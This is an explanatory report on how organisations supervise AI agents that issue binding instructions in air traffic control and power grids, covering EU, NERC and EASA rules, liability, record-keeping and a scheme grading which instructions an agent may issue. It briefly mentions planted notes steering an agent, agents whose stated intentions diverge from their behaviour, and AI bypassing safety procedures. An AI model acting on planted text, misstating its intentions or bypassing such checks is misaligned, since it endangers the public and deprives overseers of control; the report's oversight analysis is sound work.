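# Supervising autonomous AI agents that issue binding instructions in critical infrastructure

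## What a binding instruction is and who issues one today

Air traffic controllers, grid operators and rail dispatchers run systems by giving instructions to other people and other people's machines. A controller instructs the pilots who fly the aircraft in her sector, and a transmission company's operators instruct the power stations on its network. Computers have supplied control rooms with forecasts and warnings for decades. Newer systems called AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, can also draft the instructions or even send them. An organisation that wants to use an agent has to decide how much authority to give it and how to supervise its use of that authority.

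A binding instruction is a message that its recipient, a person or a machine, must carry out unless it has one of a few recognised reasons to refuse. A pilot may decline a climb that the aircraft cannot perform, and a plant operator may decline an order that would injure someone or wreck a turbine, but neither may decline because they would have planned things differently. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British air traffic company NATS and its research partners, calls the controller's instructions "mandatory". The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the continent's grid, defines an operating instruction as a command to change or preserve the state of grid equipment, which excludes a mere discussion of options.

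A binding instruction obliges another party to act, which distinguishes it from a forecast, advice or a control signal. Suppose that on a hot afternoon, software predicts that a power line will reach 105 per cent of its rating at five o'clock. This is a forecast, and ignoring it breaks no rule. A planning tool then proposes lowering a nearby power station's output from 200 to 160 megawatts. This is advice, and the person who receives it may choose another remedy. When the grid operator tells the station to be at 160 megawatts by a quarter to five, that is a binding instruction, and the station is obliged to follow it. Inside the plant, a governor closes a steam valve to bring the output down. The governor sends only a control signal, because the signal stays within one machine under one owner, with no second party who could mishear it, question it or be held responsible for obeying it.

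The same wording can be advice or a binding instruction. "Lower the station to 160 megawatts" is advice when it appears on a planner's screen and an instruction when the station receives it by telephone. If the planner forwards every proposal unread, the proposals are formally advice but in practice instructions.

### The seven steps of an instruction

An instruction passes through seven steps from the first idea to the finished action. The table shows these steps for a climb clearance and for an order to take a power line out of service for repair.

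| Step | Climb clearance | Switching order |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The controller looks for a level to which the aircraft can climb | A dispatcher writes a switching ticket, the ordered list of operations that will isolate the line |
| Check | She compares the climb with the paths of other aircraft | A colleague compares the ticket with the network diagram and calculates where the current will go |
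| Approve | She decides, usually within seconds | The dispatcher in charge signs the ticket |
| Issue | She speaks the clearance over the radio | The dispatcher sends the order to the substation |
| Acknowledge | The pilot reads the level back | The substation operator repeats the order |
| Carry out | The crew selects the level and climbs | The operator opens the breaker and the disconnectors, tests that the line is dead and earths it |
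| Confirm | The controller watches the altitude on her display | The operator reports back, and the dispatcher sees the breaker open and the current at zero |

A fail-safe instruction leaves the system safe even if no further instruction follows. NATS's basic training course teaches trainees to control this way throughout, and Carvell and colleagues describe an example from it. Two aircraft, BAW123 and AEU666, are in conflict, and the controller has to keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AEU666 is level at 35,000 feet, while BAW123 is at 29,000 feet, wants 37,000 and climbs 1,500 feet a minute. They are 60 miles apart and approach each other head-on at 15 miles a minute. If the controller cleared BAW123 straight to 37,000 feet, it would be at 34,500 feet after 3 minutes 40 seconds, when only 5 miles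 remain, and at 35,000 feet after 4 minutes, when the aircraft meet. So she clears it to 34,000 feet, which keeps it at least 1,000 feet below AEU666 however fast it climbs, even if the radio then fails.

The switching order needs a different calculation. Suppose the line due for repair carries 240 amperes and runs parallel to a second line, which carries 180 and has a rating of 400. When the first line opens, its current moves to the second, which then carries 420 amperes, 5 per cent above its rating. The dispatcher must therefore first shift 60 amperes of load to another circuit, so that the second line carries only 360. The order of the steps also matters, because a ticket can be dangerous even if each step is correct on its own. A disconnector cannot interrupt load current, so an operator who opens it before the breaker draws an arc.

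The two chains also run at very different speeds. The controller may plan, check and approve a clearance in a single mental step, whereas a dispatcher in Shenzhen used to spend about 30 minutes reviewing a single ticket, according to the Chinese newspaper 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026). A half-hour review leaves time to involve a second person, but when a clearance has to go out in seconds, that person must already be listening.

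Acknowledgement is very important in both trades. Engineers at a Shanghai grid company designed speech-recognition software that has the operator repeat each instruction on the ticket twice and requires both repetitions to succeed before the operation goes ahead (陆, 汪 and colleagues, 2024, *基于机器学习的电力系统操作票语音指令识别的应用研究*). A Chinese patent, *Networked order interaction system for distribution network*, describes software that turns a dispatcher's entry into a preliminary order and a formal one, which would give the recipient time to prepare and to object.

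Confirmation is harder when the recipients are small and numerous. At a forum in Haikou, covered in 经济参考报's *电力如何被调度？* (2026), a manager from a subsidiary of China Southern Power Grid complained that instructions to rooftop solar installations fail to get through and the results fail to come back. For these installations, the chain can break at the fourth step and again at the seventh. China Southern's five provinces had about 87 gigawatts of small-scale solar capacity in September 2026.

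### Machines that already issue binding instructions

Software has long issued binding instructions in some narrow jobs. In many electricity markets, a program runs every five minutes. It takes the generators' price offers, the expected demand and the limits of the network, finds the cheapest combination that respects those limits, and sends each generator a target. A station at 200 megawatts that receives a target of 215 must raise its output by 3 megawatts a minute. A market with 300 generators would issue 86,400 targets a day, too many for anyone to read. Human operators watch the totals and intervene when something looks wrong. Southern China is moving the same way. Long Yun, a senior official at the region's dispatch centre, told the Haikou forum that market results increasingly determine how dispatched equipment runs, while the dispatchers remain responsible for the security of the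 grid.

On railways with radio-based signalling, a trackside computer issues each train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point. An onboard computer applies the brakes if the driver is about to pass that point. Cockpit collision-avoidance equipment issues an instruction to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and pilots follow it even if it contradicts a controller's instruction.

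A case from a distribution grid shows how much such automation can do without an AI agent. *开关拒动仍能自动隔离 浙江配网“自愈”能力再升级* (朱 and 钱, 2026), an account from the provincial grid company State Grid Zhejiang, describes a fault on a 10-kilovolt line in Shaoxing on 6 September 2026. The automation software tried to isolate the fault by remote control, but the switch jammed. Older software would have stopped and waited for a person. The new version isolated the fault by widening the isolated area to the next level of switches. It could do this because it checked whether its first command had worked, and because engineers had specified in advance what should happen if it had not.

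All of these machines meet that last condition. A signalling engineer can list every input that determines a movement authority. A market run may produce a surprising result, but anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation and check the result against the written constraints.

### What changes when the issuer is an agent

Nobody can list in advance all the material that an agent built on a language model will take in. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a tutorial for power engineers, point out that grid work mixes market manuals and outage reports with telemetry and weather forecasts, and the ability to handle that mixture is the reason for wanting an agent. The same ability means that a badly worded maintenance note, or one planted by an attacker, can influence an instruction. Two descriptions of the same overload may also lead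 to different plans, both written in sentences that a recipient can misread.

The reasoning in between is the hardest part to supervise. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and Rojas and colleagues note that nothing in this training enforces the laws of electrical circuits or the limits of a power line. The model writes correct and incorrect figures in the same format and with the same confidence, so an operator would have to rerun the calculation to tell them apart. Experienced supervisors listen for hesitation in a colleague's voice, but the model's text does not give them that clue. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, do not write misleading prose, but their policy is stored in numerical weights that no engineer can read as a rule.

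Giving the model proper tools helps a lot. In one of the tutorial's tests, which involved scheduling electric-car charging, a language model on its own left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as an agent that handed the arithmetic to an optimisation program. In a second test, an agent with access to grid software had to repair networks that had lost equipment. It cut the total number of limit violations by 52.3 per cent but repaired only 17 of the 39 cases. Reliable arithmetic does not guarantee that the agent will find a remedy, so a supervisor has to plan for the cases in which it finds none.

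### Where deployment stands in late 2026

Human controllers still make the core decisions in air traffic control. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no operational system automates these decisions, and that existing tools predict flight paths and flag conflicts without suggesting what to do. They name ARGOS, a prototype at the European agency Eurocontrol, as the closest to automating them. Their own agents in Project Bluebird direct only simulated aircraft.

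The most prominent new tool works one level up, on the flow of traffic. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) on 21 September 2026, at the three main airports around Washington. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* puts the contract with its builder, Air Space Intelligence, at nearly $876 million over 12 years. The software combines about 200 data streams, including weather, schedules and controller staffing, to predict congestion and propose changes to routes and departure times. NASA's *Multi-Center Traffic Management Advisor* describes an earlier tool that helped traffic managers plan arrivals at busy airports. SMART predicts further ahead and covers more of the system.

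Under the definition above, SMART produces advice. According to an FAA statement quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, FAA staff review every recommendation, and the leadership of each local facility can accept or decline it. The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, went further in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, saying "The machine never makes a decision." Controllers still separate the aircraft. But accepted advice does change flights, and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said at the launch that "we are now making those subtle trajectory changes". How much the human decision matters will depend on how often, and on what grounds, reviewers reject a recommendation.

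Don Beyer, whose Virginia congressional district includes Reagan National Airport, objected that the FAA was using his constituents as guinea pigs for an unproven system. Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that by 2 October a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries. The controllers' union had no part in designing or testing the tool. According to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, the union declined to judge the tool's effect on its members.

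On the grid, most published work on language-model agents still uses recorded data and simulators, as the tests by Rojas and colleagues do. Chinese companies have put such systems into control rooms, often calling them "AI dispatchers", though the name overstates what they do. In Hangzhou, the shift leader Mo Yajun types a problem into a system called Guangqing, which returns a load map and a plan for rerouting supply. Her team issues the orders based on those plans and saves at least half an hour each time, she says in *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026). Jiaxing's "virtual chief dispatcher", Qihang, writes switching tickets and sends out work orders automatically, but China Daily (2025) describes it as an aid to the human dispatcher.

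Shenzhen's system, Lingxi, has taken over more of the checking. It reviews a ticket in ten-odd seconds and has cut the signals a dispatcher monitors from 750 a day to fewer than 50, according to grid company figures reported by 科技日报. This reduces the dispatcher's workload, but the dispatcher now relies on the software to assess the other 700 or more signals correctly.

Only one report describes an agent that clearly does more than assist. *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (Xinhua Silk Road, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 a reinforcement-learning agent in Xinchang County responded to a surge of solar power by issuing commands to halt hydropower units and by changing the operation of five lines. If the agent did this alone, it issued binding instructions on a live grid. But the report appears to rest on the company's own account and does not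 mention whether a dispatcher approved the commands, so it is weak evidence that any control room has handed over that authority.

The industry expects people to keep making the decisions for a long time, according to 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026). Researchers at South China University of Technology propose a gradual route that starts with specialised assistants, moves to cooperation across several control desks, and ends with agents that run dispatch from end to end under human supervision (朱, *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*, 2026).

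Anyone judging such an arrangement can ignore what the software is called and ask who may originate an instruction, who verifies it, and who notices when it goes wrong. In the case of the jammed switch in Shaoxing, the automation software originated the command and detected that it had failed, but it is unclear who verified the command. The published account of Xinchang identifies only the originator.

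## What the rules require and who is answerable

On the North American grid, an operating instruction is by definition a command from a person. European law allows a machine to act alone but places duties on the companies that build and deploy it. A designer therefore has to read the rules for the agent's location and industry before settling anything else about it. Those rules determine whether the agent may issue instructions at all, how much human oversight it needs, and who answers for the damage if an instruction is wrong.

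### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves most of its heavy duties for high-risk systems, and Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk. The entry on critical infrastructure covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. It leaves out railways and air traffic, which the Act covers through product-safety law.

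The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrow this entry. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, a system is covered only if it is intended as a safety component, for use in one of the listed sectors, and the company deploying it has the status of a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The high-risk duties would not apply to an identical agent at a small distribution company without that status. A safety component must also protect the infrastructure directly, so software that only informs people or lowers costs is not covered.

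The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies this test to examples. It classes software that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not software that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage, because the operator decides what to do and a false warning does not itself cause an outage. None of the electricity examples issues orders. By analogy with the traffic lights, an agent that orders load taken off an overloaded line would probably be high-risk, but probably not if it could only recommend doing so. The boundary is unclear even in the published examples, which list software that detects anomalies in grid data as both high-risk and not high-risk, in nearly the same words.

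Another law firm's article, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, says a system also qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. Almost any agent that issues switching orders would meet that test. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a designer who intends to let an agent issue orders on a designated company's grid should plan for high-risk status.

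The high-risk duties for Annex III systems do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, and the amending law took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). McCann FitzGerald adds that a system already in use on the new date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private grid company that starts using an agent in November 2027 would therefore have no high-risk duties at first. The exemption might not last long, because replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change.

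### What oversight the Act demands

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

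Article 14 does not require a person to approve each instruction. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, likewise read the Act as permitting fully automated operation. They would accept it for balancing load within milliseconds, where no human could react in time, but they recommend that a person give approval before a network is reconfigured or service is restored. Switching orders fall into this second group. The Act leaves the choice to the provider and the deployer.

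Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A grid company would have to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager who assigns one dispatcher to watch six agents could find it hard to show that the dispatcher has that support. The company must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. It must tell its workers before introducing the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

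Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a formal conformity assessment. A grid company could take on these duties without realising it if it buys a planning assistant that only recommends switching orders and a year later lets it send them. The vendor may not have done any of the work these duties require. The contract should therefore state from the start whether the vendor supports using its product to issue instructions.

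### Aviation's separate route

Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to air traffic control, but the Commission has to take them into account when it writes rules under the EU's aviation safety regulation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the technical work. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, classifies systems by how much authority the human user keeps. The examples in this table are illustrations.

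| EASA level | Role of the AI | Human authority | Example in a control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports perception and analysis | Full | Software highlights two aircraft on converging paths |
| 1B | Supports decisions | Full | Software suggests 34,000 feet, and the controller speaks the clearance |
| 2A | Cooperates on tasks the human directs | Full | Software transmits the clearances that the controller has chosen |
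| 2B | Collaborates and takes some decisions | Partial | Software clears some of the aircraft while the controller handles the rest |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a human can override it | Limited | Software separates all the traffic and alerts a controller when it needs help |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no possibility of override | None | Software separates the traffic with no controller able to intervene |

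A machine begins to originate binding instructions at Level 2B. The concept paper offers guidance for Levels 1 and 2 only, so a developer aiming higher has no agreed method for showing that the system is acceptable. The Maastricht centre aims that high with ARGOS, the Eurocontrol prototype. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, lists fully automated separation of aircraft in simple traffic situations as an objective and plans to use the existing certification process.

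International rules define a clearance as an authorisation under conditions that an air traffic control unit specifies. A unit need not be a person, so this definition leaves room for software to issue clearances. The licensing rules, however, assume a human controller, so a designer would have to agree with the national authority which licensed controller is in charge of a sector while the software is clearing aircraft in it.

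### North American grid rules

The reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) bind the companies that run the high-voltage grid, and in the United States a violation can bring a fine of more than $1 million a day. NERC defines an Operating Instruction as a command by "operating personnel" responsible for running the grid in real time. One standard requires power stations and other recipients to obey such a command unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. Under this definition, an order that an AI agent originates and sends by itself is not an Operating Instruction, so the owner of a power station could dispute any duty under that standard to obey it.

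Transmission operators and the other organisations that direct the grid must also staff their real-time desks with people who hold a NERC certificate, earned by examination. NERC defines a system operator as an individual at a control centre, so software cannot hold the certificate or staff the desk.

The simplest lawful arrangement is for a certified operator to adopt the agent's draft and issue it as her own command. The targets set by the five-minute dispatch programs described earlier bind generators through the rules of each market instead. An agent could influence those targets by supplying a program with a demand forecast or a network limit, without issuing an Operating Instruction. Its supervisors would then have to check those inputs as carefully as they would an order.

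In a November 2024 white paper on the use of AI in real-time operations, NERC said that the operator should have the final input on actions that AI generates. The white paper is not enforceable, but it agrees with the binding definition. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, described a similar division of labour in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (August 2025), in which the software provides recommendations and the operators make the decisions.

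An operator can have the "final input" on a command without checking it, because the definition requires only that she issue the command. If she accepts 300 proposals in a 12-hour shift, she has the final input on all of them but an average of only 2 minutes 24 seconds for each, even if she does no other work. The evidence on whether operators check proposals belongs with the design of the approval step.

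### What the cyber agencies advise

Six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), addresses operators of critical infrastructure among others. Its main advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Few people would describe a climb clearance or a switching order as low-risk and non-sensitive, so taken literally, the advice rules out most uses relevant to an air traffic or grid control room, at least for agents built on language models, which are the guidance's main subject.

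Other passages are less strict. The agencies recommend that several agents approve an action of moderate stakes, and that a human also approve a high-stakes action before any agent carries it out. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Organisations should rank actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and put in writing who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. These recommendations would make little sense if the agencies expected nobody to use agents for serious work, so they seem to advise against such work for now and describe the minimum precautions for organisations that go ahead.

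The earlier *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI of all kinds in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published it with eight partners, including the FBI and the German and Dutch cyber authorities. The agencies warn that models can drift away from how the real process behaves, and that AI can bypass safety procedures. According to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch, the four principles are to understand AI's risks, consider whether a use is justified, govern and test it, and build in human oversight along with other safety practices.

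Neither document is law, and an organisation can depart from both without being fined, but they may still matter in court. Published advice from the national cyber agency is an obvious standard for judging whether a company took reasonable care. A company that lets an agent issue high-impact instructions without human approval should therefore write down its reasons beforehand.

### Who answers for the harm

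European air traffic researchers have studied liability for longer than most. In the ALIAS project, the European University Institute and the consultancy Deep Blue studied how responsibility for an accident is divided among individual operators, service providers and technology producers (*Final Project Report*). A related paper, *Liability and automation*, describes the "legal case", a method used alongside the usual safety case to find and address legal problems early in a project.

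The developers of ARGOS applied this method to their own software. According to Hendrickx's slides, the result was that liability shifts from operators, meaning the individual controllers, to organisations and producers, and the grounds for it shift from negligence to defectiveness. The slides do not include the reasoning, but the difference between the two grounds explains much of it. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a court examines what a person did. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and its producer can be liable even if every engineer was careful. As software takes over the decisions, a court has less human conduct and more of the product to examine.

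The switching order described earlier illustrates the difference. A dispatcher plans to take one line out of service, after which a second line will carry 360 amperes. Suppose an agent writes the ticket and a human approves it. The second line then overheats and trips because its rating has been only 340 amperes since a repair in June. Who is at fault depends on where the error arose. If the company never updated its database, which still lists 400 amperes, the company was negligent. If the database listed 340 and the agent misread it, the agent's producer may have sold a defective product. If the approver's screen showed 360 amperes against a limit of 340 and she signed anyway, the fault is at least partly hers.

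Under the EU's product liability directive of 1985, a producer is liable only if its product is shown to be defective, which is difficult to prove. Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues, in *Relevance of Risk-benefit for Assessing Defectiveness of a Product*, describe a long debate over whether to consider only the safety people may expect or to weigh a product's risks against its benefits. The choice could decide a case. Suppose an agent issues one unsafe clearance in 100,000 and human controllers issue three in 100,000. The producer would argue that the agent prevents two dangerous errors for each one it makes. A victim would answer that no competent controller would have made this particular error.

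A new directive expressly treats software as a product and makes it easier for claimants to obtain evidence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only natural persons can claim under it, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. An airline with a damaged aircraft or a factory without power would have to rely on contracts and ordinary negligence law, so the agreement between the vendor and the grid company will often determine who pays.

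In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, responsibility tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where an indicator light led the operators to believe that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the command to close, yet public accounts emphasised operator error.

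Experiments on blame have produced mixed results. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge crashes of partly automated cars and found the result given in the title. Liu and Du (2022) reported the opposite tendency in *Blame attribution asymmetry in human–automation cooperation*, with people blaming the automation and its creators more. Both studies measured people's reactions to reading about imaginary crashes, so they are poor evidence of what an accident investigator or a court would conclude. European rules on aviation incident reporting offer a different reply to Elish. They follow a principle called just culture, which protects front-line staff from punishment for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence.

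Elish's prediction and the one from the ARGOS legal case can both come true in the same accident, because financial liability can shift to producers and organisations while the personal consequences remain with the people in the control room. *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012) recounts how a passenger jet and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board. The collision-avoidance equipment had told the passenger crew to climb while the controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. A Barcelona appeal court later held the equipment's makers liable to bereaved families, and a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air navigation company. The controller had been working alone that night with degraded equipment, and in 2004 a man who had lost his family in the crash killed him.

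### What the record must contain

For the overheated line, an investigator needs to know which rating the agent read and which one the approver saw. Without that, the clearest surviving evidence is the approver's signature. A good record therefore protects control room staff as well as helping the courts.

The organisation must save what the agent read and produced at the time, because running the agent again will not recover the missing information. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may act differently even when the prompt appears identical. The table lists the minimum the organisation must save for the switching order, assuming the database was out of date.

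| What to record | Entry in the example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The data the agent used, with source and time | Rating of 400 amperes, read from the asset database at 14:02 | Whether the data were wrong or the agent misread them |
| Versions of the model, its prompts, its tools and the network data | Vendor's model update of 3 May | Whether a change by the producer or by the company played a part |
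| The authority limits in force and the person who set them | Head of operations, 1 March: tickets allowed on this line with approval | Whether the agent exceeded its authority, and who granted it |
| The proposal and the result of every check | 360 amperes, 90 per cent of rating, passed | Whether a safeguard failed |
| The approver's name, what the screen showed and how long she had | "90 per cent", approved after 20 seconds | Whether she could have noticed the error |
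| The exact instruction and the recipient's reply | Sent at 14:05, repeated correctly at 14:06 | Whether the recipient misunderstood |
| Independent measurements of the result | 360 amperes, line tripped at 14:31 | Whether the instruction caused the harm |

The agent's explanation belongs in the file too, but only as a claim to compare with the other entries. The agencies recommend looking for discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour.

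When several agents work together, each needs its own identity in the record. The agencies describe a case in which separate agents plan, retrieve information and act, and nobody can determine afterwards which one caused an error. They recommend giving each agent a distinct cryptographic identity, keeping a single log of all exchanges between agents, and recording every delegation from one agent to another. They also recommend that agents have no write access to the logs.

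The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is far too short for a serious accident. Eurocontrol staff were still discussing the legal consequences of Überlingen in October 2012, more than ten years after the collision. Keeping complete records for that long is affordable. If an agent issues 400 instructions a day and each record is 5 megabytes, ten years of records come to about 7.3 terabytes, which fits on one large disk, with a second for backup.

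## Deciding which instructions the agent may issue

The record for the overheated line has a one-line entry for the agent's authority limits, the written list of instruction types, ranges and conditions within which it may issue instructions. A working list needs far more detail, because an agent that can write any sentence can also write an instruction that nobody foresaw. For the same reason, the agent may issue only instructions that the list allows. The organisation decides how much of what the law permits to include in the list.

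### Listing and grading the instruction types

A designer starts by reading several months of the control room's logs and grouping the instructions by what they order, for which equipment and in what amount. "Raise or lower the output of a named station by up to 5 megawatts" is narrow enough to grade, but "dispatch generation" is too broad because it covers both a change of 5 megawatts and the shutdown of a whole plant. The designer also includes rare instructions, for which the emergency procedures are a better source than the logs.

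Each type then receives four grades. The thresholds below are illustrative, and an organisation would have to set its own.

| What to grade | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the worst outcome | Extra cost, or voltage briefly outside its permitted band | Damaged equipment or a short local outage | Death, serious injury or a wide outage |
| Reversibility | A second instruction restores the old state within 15 minutes | Restoring it takes longer | Nothing restores it |
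| Time for a person to act | More than 10 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes | Less than 2 minutes |
| Predictability of the effect | Past predictions matched measurements in similar conditions | Part of the effect depends on estimates | Nobody has compared predictions with measurements |

Severity is the worst credible result of a wrong instruction, so a good safety record does not lower it. The time grade has to be calculated, because a person gets only part of the time before a deadline. Suppose a power line at 105 per cent of its rating will overheat in 20 minutes, and the remedy is to cut a power station's output by 40 megawatts. At 4 megawatts a minute, the cut takes 10 minutes. The agent needs 2 minutes to plan and check the instruction, and sending it and hearing it repeated back takes another minute. That leaves a person 7 minutes to decide.

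The grades lead to one of four modes:

- Advise only: a person reads the agent's proposal and, if she agrees, issues the instruction herself.
- Issue after approval: the agent's instruction waits until an approver consents.
- Issue unless vetoed: the agent announces the instruction and sends it after a set delay unless someone stops it.
- Issue and report: the agent sends the instruction at once and informs a person afterwards.

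If the supervisor does not respond, perhaps because she has left her desk or her screen has frozen, an instruction that needs her approval is held, but one that she can only veto is issued. A veto therefore suits only instructions where failing to issue one does more harm than occasionally issuing a wrong one.

The rules are applied in a fixed order, and the first row that fits determines the mode. Adding the four grades into a score instead could rank a potentially fatal order as safer than a harmless one. Re-energising a repaired line gets a 3 for severity, because a mistake could kill someone still working on it, and a 1 for everything else, for a total of 6. A harmless voltage adjustment with a 1 for severity and a 2 for everything else totals 7.

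| Grades | Mode |
|---|---|
| Predictability is 3 | Advise only |
| Severity or reversibility is 2 or 3 | Issue after approval |
| Severity and reversibility are 1, predictability is 2 | Issue unless vetoed |
| Severity, reversibility and predictability are all 1 | Issue and report |

If a row calls for approval or a veto but the time grade is 3, the instruction moves to "advise only", because consent given in under two minutes would be a formality. People then have to prepare the decision in advance or leave the emergency to simpler protective equipment.

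A finished entry also states the conditions under which it applies and the date it expires. For example, an entry might allow the agent to raise or lower Station A's output by up to 5 megawatts at a time, staying within 15 megawatts of the last schedule a person approved. The entry might apply only while all lines are in service and regional demand is between 600 and 1,100 megawatts, and expire on 31 March.

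### Five grid instructions

The table applies these rules to an imaginary regional grid. The grades appear in the order severity, reversibility, time and predictability.

| Instruction | Grades | Mode | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower one station by 5 megawatts | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Issue and report | A mistake costs a little money, and a second order corrects it within minutes |
| Switch in a capacitor bank to raise the local voltage | 1, 1, 1, 2 | Issue unless vetoed within 3 minutes | The effect depends on rooftop solar output, which the company only estimates |
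| Lower one station by 40 megawatts to relieve an overloaded line | 2, 1, 2, 1 | Issue after approval | The current may move to another line and trip it, and a person has 7 minutes to look |
| Take a line out of service for repair | 3, 2, 1, 1 | Issue after approval | A wrong step can kill a member of the crew, and the work is rarely urgent |
| Disconnect 50 megawatts of customers | 3, 2, 3, 2 | Advise only | About 25,000 homes using 2 kilowatts each lose power, some of them with medical equipment |

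The two orders to lower a station differ only in size, so the instruction type has to include the range. The capacitor entry could move to "issue and report" if the company installed meters on the solar panels and the agent's predictions then proved accurate. On the North American grid, even the first two would count as Operating Instructions only if a certified operator issued them herself.

Disconnecting customers, which engineers call load shedding, is the hardest case because it is serious enough to warrant a human decision but may be too urgent to wait for one. Relays already handle some of these cases by disconnecting customers automatically when the grid's frequency falls below a set value. They react in a fraction of a second, and an engineer can list every condition that triggers them. An agent is more useful before an emergency, when it can keep an up-to-date list of the circuits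 to disconnect first, leaving out hospitals. A dispatcher can review that list at the start of her shift, when she has time, and give the order from it if she later has to shed load.

Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation where people are too slow to react, but they too want people to make the strategic trade-offs in a large-scale failure.

### What the published scales leave open

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels for remotely operated machines. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, reviews their scale and its successors. At Level 5, the computer acts if the human approves. At Level 6, it informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but Sheridan and Verplank left the designer to decide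 how much time that is. At Level 7, it acts and then always reports what it did. From Level 8 upwards, people learn of an action only if they ask or if the computer decides to tell them, which rules these levels out for binding instructions.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens extended the idea in 2000. As de Rooij explains, they divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it, and gave each stage its own level of automation. A grid company can then let software collect and analyse every measurement while a dispatcher still chooses the action. The three researchers also suggested that the right level depends on the risks of automating the function, but they did not provide a way to compare those risks. A designer still has to distinguish a 5-megawatt decision from a 40-megawatt one within the same stage.

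SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, defines levels of automation by the controller's job. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* calls her an "enhanced decision-maker" at Level 1, where she chooses among options that the software displays. At Level 2 she is a "director" who evaluates the software's preferred solution and has the final say. At Level 3 she is a "supervisor" who decides which aircraft the software will guide and can override it. At Level 4 she is a "safeguarder", and the software runs by itself within a predefined scope. If it is about to leave that scope, it proposes a return to Level 3 or lower. Whoever builds a Level 4 system has to define that scope, which is the difficult part. The programme expects Europe to be at Level 0 in 2030, Level 2 in 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, Level 4 in 2045.

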